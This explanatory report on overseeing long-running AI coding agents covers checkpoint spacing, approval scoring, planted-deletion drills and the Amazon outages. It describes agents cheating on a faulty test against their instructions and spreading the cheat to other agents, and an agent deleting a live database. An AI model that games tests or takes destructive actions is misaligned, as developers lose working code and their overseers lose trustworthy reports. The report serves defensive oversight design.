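Suppose that a full check takes 30 minutes, redoing a change takes 20, and 1% of changes contain damage of this kind. The best spacing is about 17 changes. For a run of 200 changes, the totals are:

| Changes between checkpoints | Checking | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 0.7 hours | 100.7 hours |
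| 5 | 20 hours | 2 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 | 10 hours | 3.7 hours | 13.7 hours |
| 20 | 5 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| 50 | 2 hours | 17 hours | 19 hours |

The total changes little between 10 and 20, so a rough guess at q is good enough. The model assumes two faults rarely occur between the same checkpoints. It also leaves out the time people spend investigating and the extra failures when agents build on broken code. Both omissions are reasons to choose a shorter spacing than the formula gives. Every release needs a checkpoint whatever the spacing, because redoing the work cannot undo harm to customers.

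### What the tools must do

These rules work only if the agent cannot switch them off. Sion and April argue that the agent's own program must not start, configure or stop the checks. When a check fails, they would give the agent an input that reproduces the fault but withhold the hidden test and any suggested repair, so that the agent cannot write code to fit the test.

A team choosing tools for long runs should look for the following:

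- The checks, the logs and the power to stop the run belong to an account that the agent cannot use.
- A removal report accompanies each change, with the reason for each removal and any remaining users of the removed code.
- Each approval records the exact version of the code, who or what approved it, and the evidence they had. For a model, the record includes the version of both the model and the software that runs it.
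- The final report lists what nobody has checked.

For the last of these, Sion and April propose a report that lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, with a person making the release decision. They avoid a single trust score because there is no evidence on how to combine such different results. Their experiment tested separate verification but not the report.

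### Directing people's attention by risk

People cannot examine every change in a long run, and most developers don't want to. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common concern, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

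Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn when to ask the developer. The developer can set hard constraints, such as a folder the agent must never change, and a program outside the model enforces them. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and whether the developer approved similar actions before. In the demonstration, Hedwig silently allowed actions scoring above 0.90, flagged those between 0.20 and 0.90 for later inspection, and asked about anything lower.

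Shukla and colleagues tested this on two small tasks with 11 changes to files, using invented approval histories. For a cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model marked as needing approval, and about two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each result comes from a single run, and Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested Hedwig with real users.

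Learning from approvals is risky for silent destructive edits. If a developer approves a damaging change without noticing, Hedwig treats the approval as evidence that similar changes are safe and prompts for approval less often. Its score also uses the model's stated confidence, but *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* cites a study in which reasoning models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. A team could use learned scores for routine additions, apply hard constraints to removals, and have people inspect a random sample of the changes the system allowed without prompting.

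Hedwig does not yet consider whether an action is reversible, though that should matter a great deal. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted an engineer's live database because a setup mistake on a new laptop made the real system look like a duplicate. A history of approved clean-ups would have made that deletion look safer than it was, so deleting live data should always require approval.

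### Planting deletions to test the whole system

A team can estimate the combined miss rate by extending the planted-deletion test from reviewers to all its checks. The deletions should include settings and whole functions as well as single statements, and the team should confirm that each one changes the program's behaviour. The team then runs every check on every change, even after another check has caught the deletion, and counts the deletions that each check misses and those that all of them miss.

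Suppose that the three checks miss 40, 50 and 60 of 100 planted deletions, and 24 get past all three. This combined miss rate of 24% is twice the 12% expected if the checks missed deletions independently. With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 33%. In a run of 200 changes, each with a 2% chance of being destructive, the chance that at least one destructive change gets past all three checks is therefore between roughly 49% and 74%. Even if the checks together caught all 100 planted deletions, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, which would leave an 11% chance of a missed destructive change in the same run.

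Planted deletions may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so these estimates are rough. The drill can also test the rest of the system. The team can leave one deletion in place, let an agent do several more tasks in the copy, and check whether the run stops, how long it takes to find the commit that made the deletion, and whether the rollback works.

### When the agent's software changes

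A drill's results apply only to the system tested, and that system may change overnight. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the software around a model, which supplies its instructions and tools and selects the information it receives. The study ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks, twice each, with the same model throughout.

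The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and did not improve significantly over time. Repeating a task on the same release changed the outcome about 12% of the time, so chance explains some of this range, but probably not all of it. The model processed an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases and 668,000 in the latest. Tokens per task rose by 52% between two releases a day apart, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. The project's automatic checks flagged none of the declines in quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe.

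Most such agents update themselves or prompt users to update, so the version can change during a run. The study measured whether agents fixed bugs, not how often they deleted needed code, but there is no reason to assume the deletion rate stays constant across versions. A reviewer's detection rate can also change with its software. When Yang and colleagues added OpenAI's security-review software to the same model, the share of flaws found fell by 8.3 percentage points. With Anthropic's equivalent, it rose by 7.7 points on the tasks the software completed.

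A team should therefore turn off automatic updates, keep one version throughout a run, and repeat the planted-deletion drill before adopting another.

### When one agent's cheating spreads

The share of destructive changes can also rise during a run because agents learn from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass this test. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

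In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the first agents had copied the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well after the cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% still cheated.

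These rates do not apply to ordinary coding, because every problem had a test that honest work could not pass. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments show a danger in the rule that no new task may start while a test fails, because if a protected test is wrong, an agent that follows the rule can continue only by cheating. Promising to accept code that passes the visible tests seems to encourage this. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that promise, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without the promise and had no earlier work to look at.

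The agent therefore needs a way to report a faulty test and have the report count as a valid result. When a reviewer rejects a cheat, the team should remove it from the code and notes that other agents read, instead of only labelling it rejected. Starting a fresh session may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Agents whose earlier record had been empty cheated 32% of the time.

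The escape formula also assumes a constant risk, which doesn't hold when damage spreads. If the share of destructive changes rises from 2% to 6% halfway through the 200-change run, the chance of an escape is 62% instead of 38%, even if the checks still miss only 12% of them.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the document also mentioned new uses of AI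 that lacked established safeguards.

Amazon disputes this account. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It had already rejected a claim that its coding agent Kiro caused a December 2025 outage at AWS, its cloud business. According to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the cause was a user's mistake in setting access controls.

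The public evidence is not enough to determine how much AI contributed to these incidents, and it does not identify a silent destructive edit by an agent in any of them. The reports agree more about the response. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Extra checks on those systems would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they apply to every change, whether or not an engineer used AI. Checking every change would also be sensible, since Amazon says its systems let one engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have.

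In November, another Amazon team released software that no person had written or reviewed. The program imitates AWS on a developer's own computer for testing (Goldberg, 2026, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*). In the original experiment, the agent wrote tests, corrected them until they passed on the real AWS, and then built a version that passed the same tests. The expected answers therefore came from AWS itself instead of the agent's assumptions. Goldberg gives no error rate, but the risk is easier to accept here than at a shop's checkout, because the software is for testing and developers can compare it with the real service.
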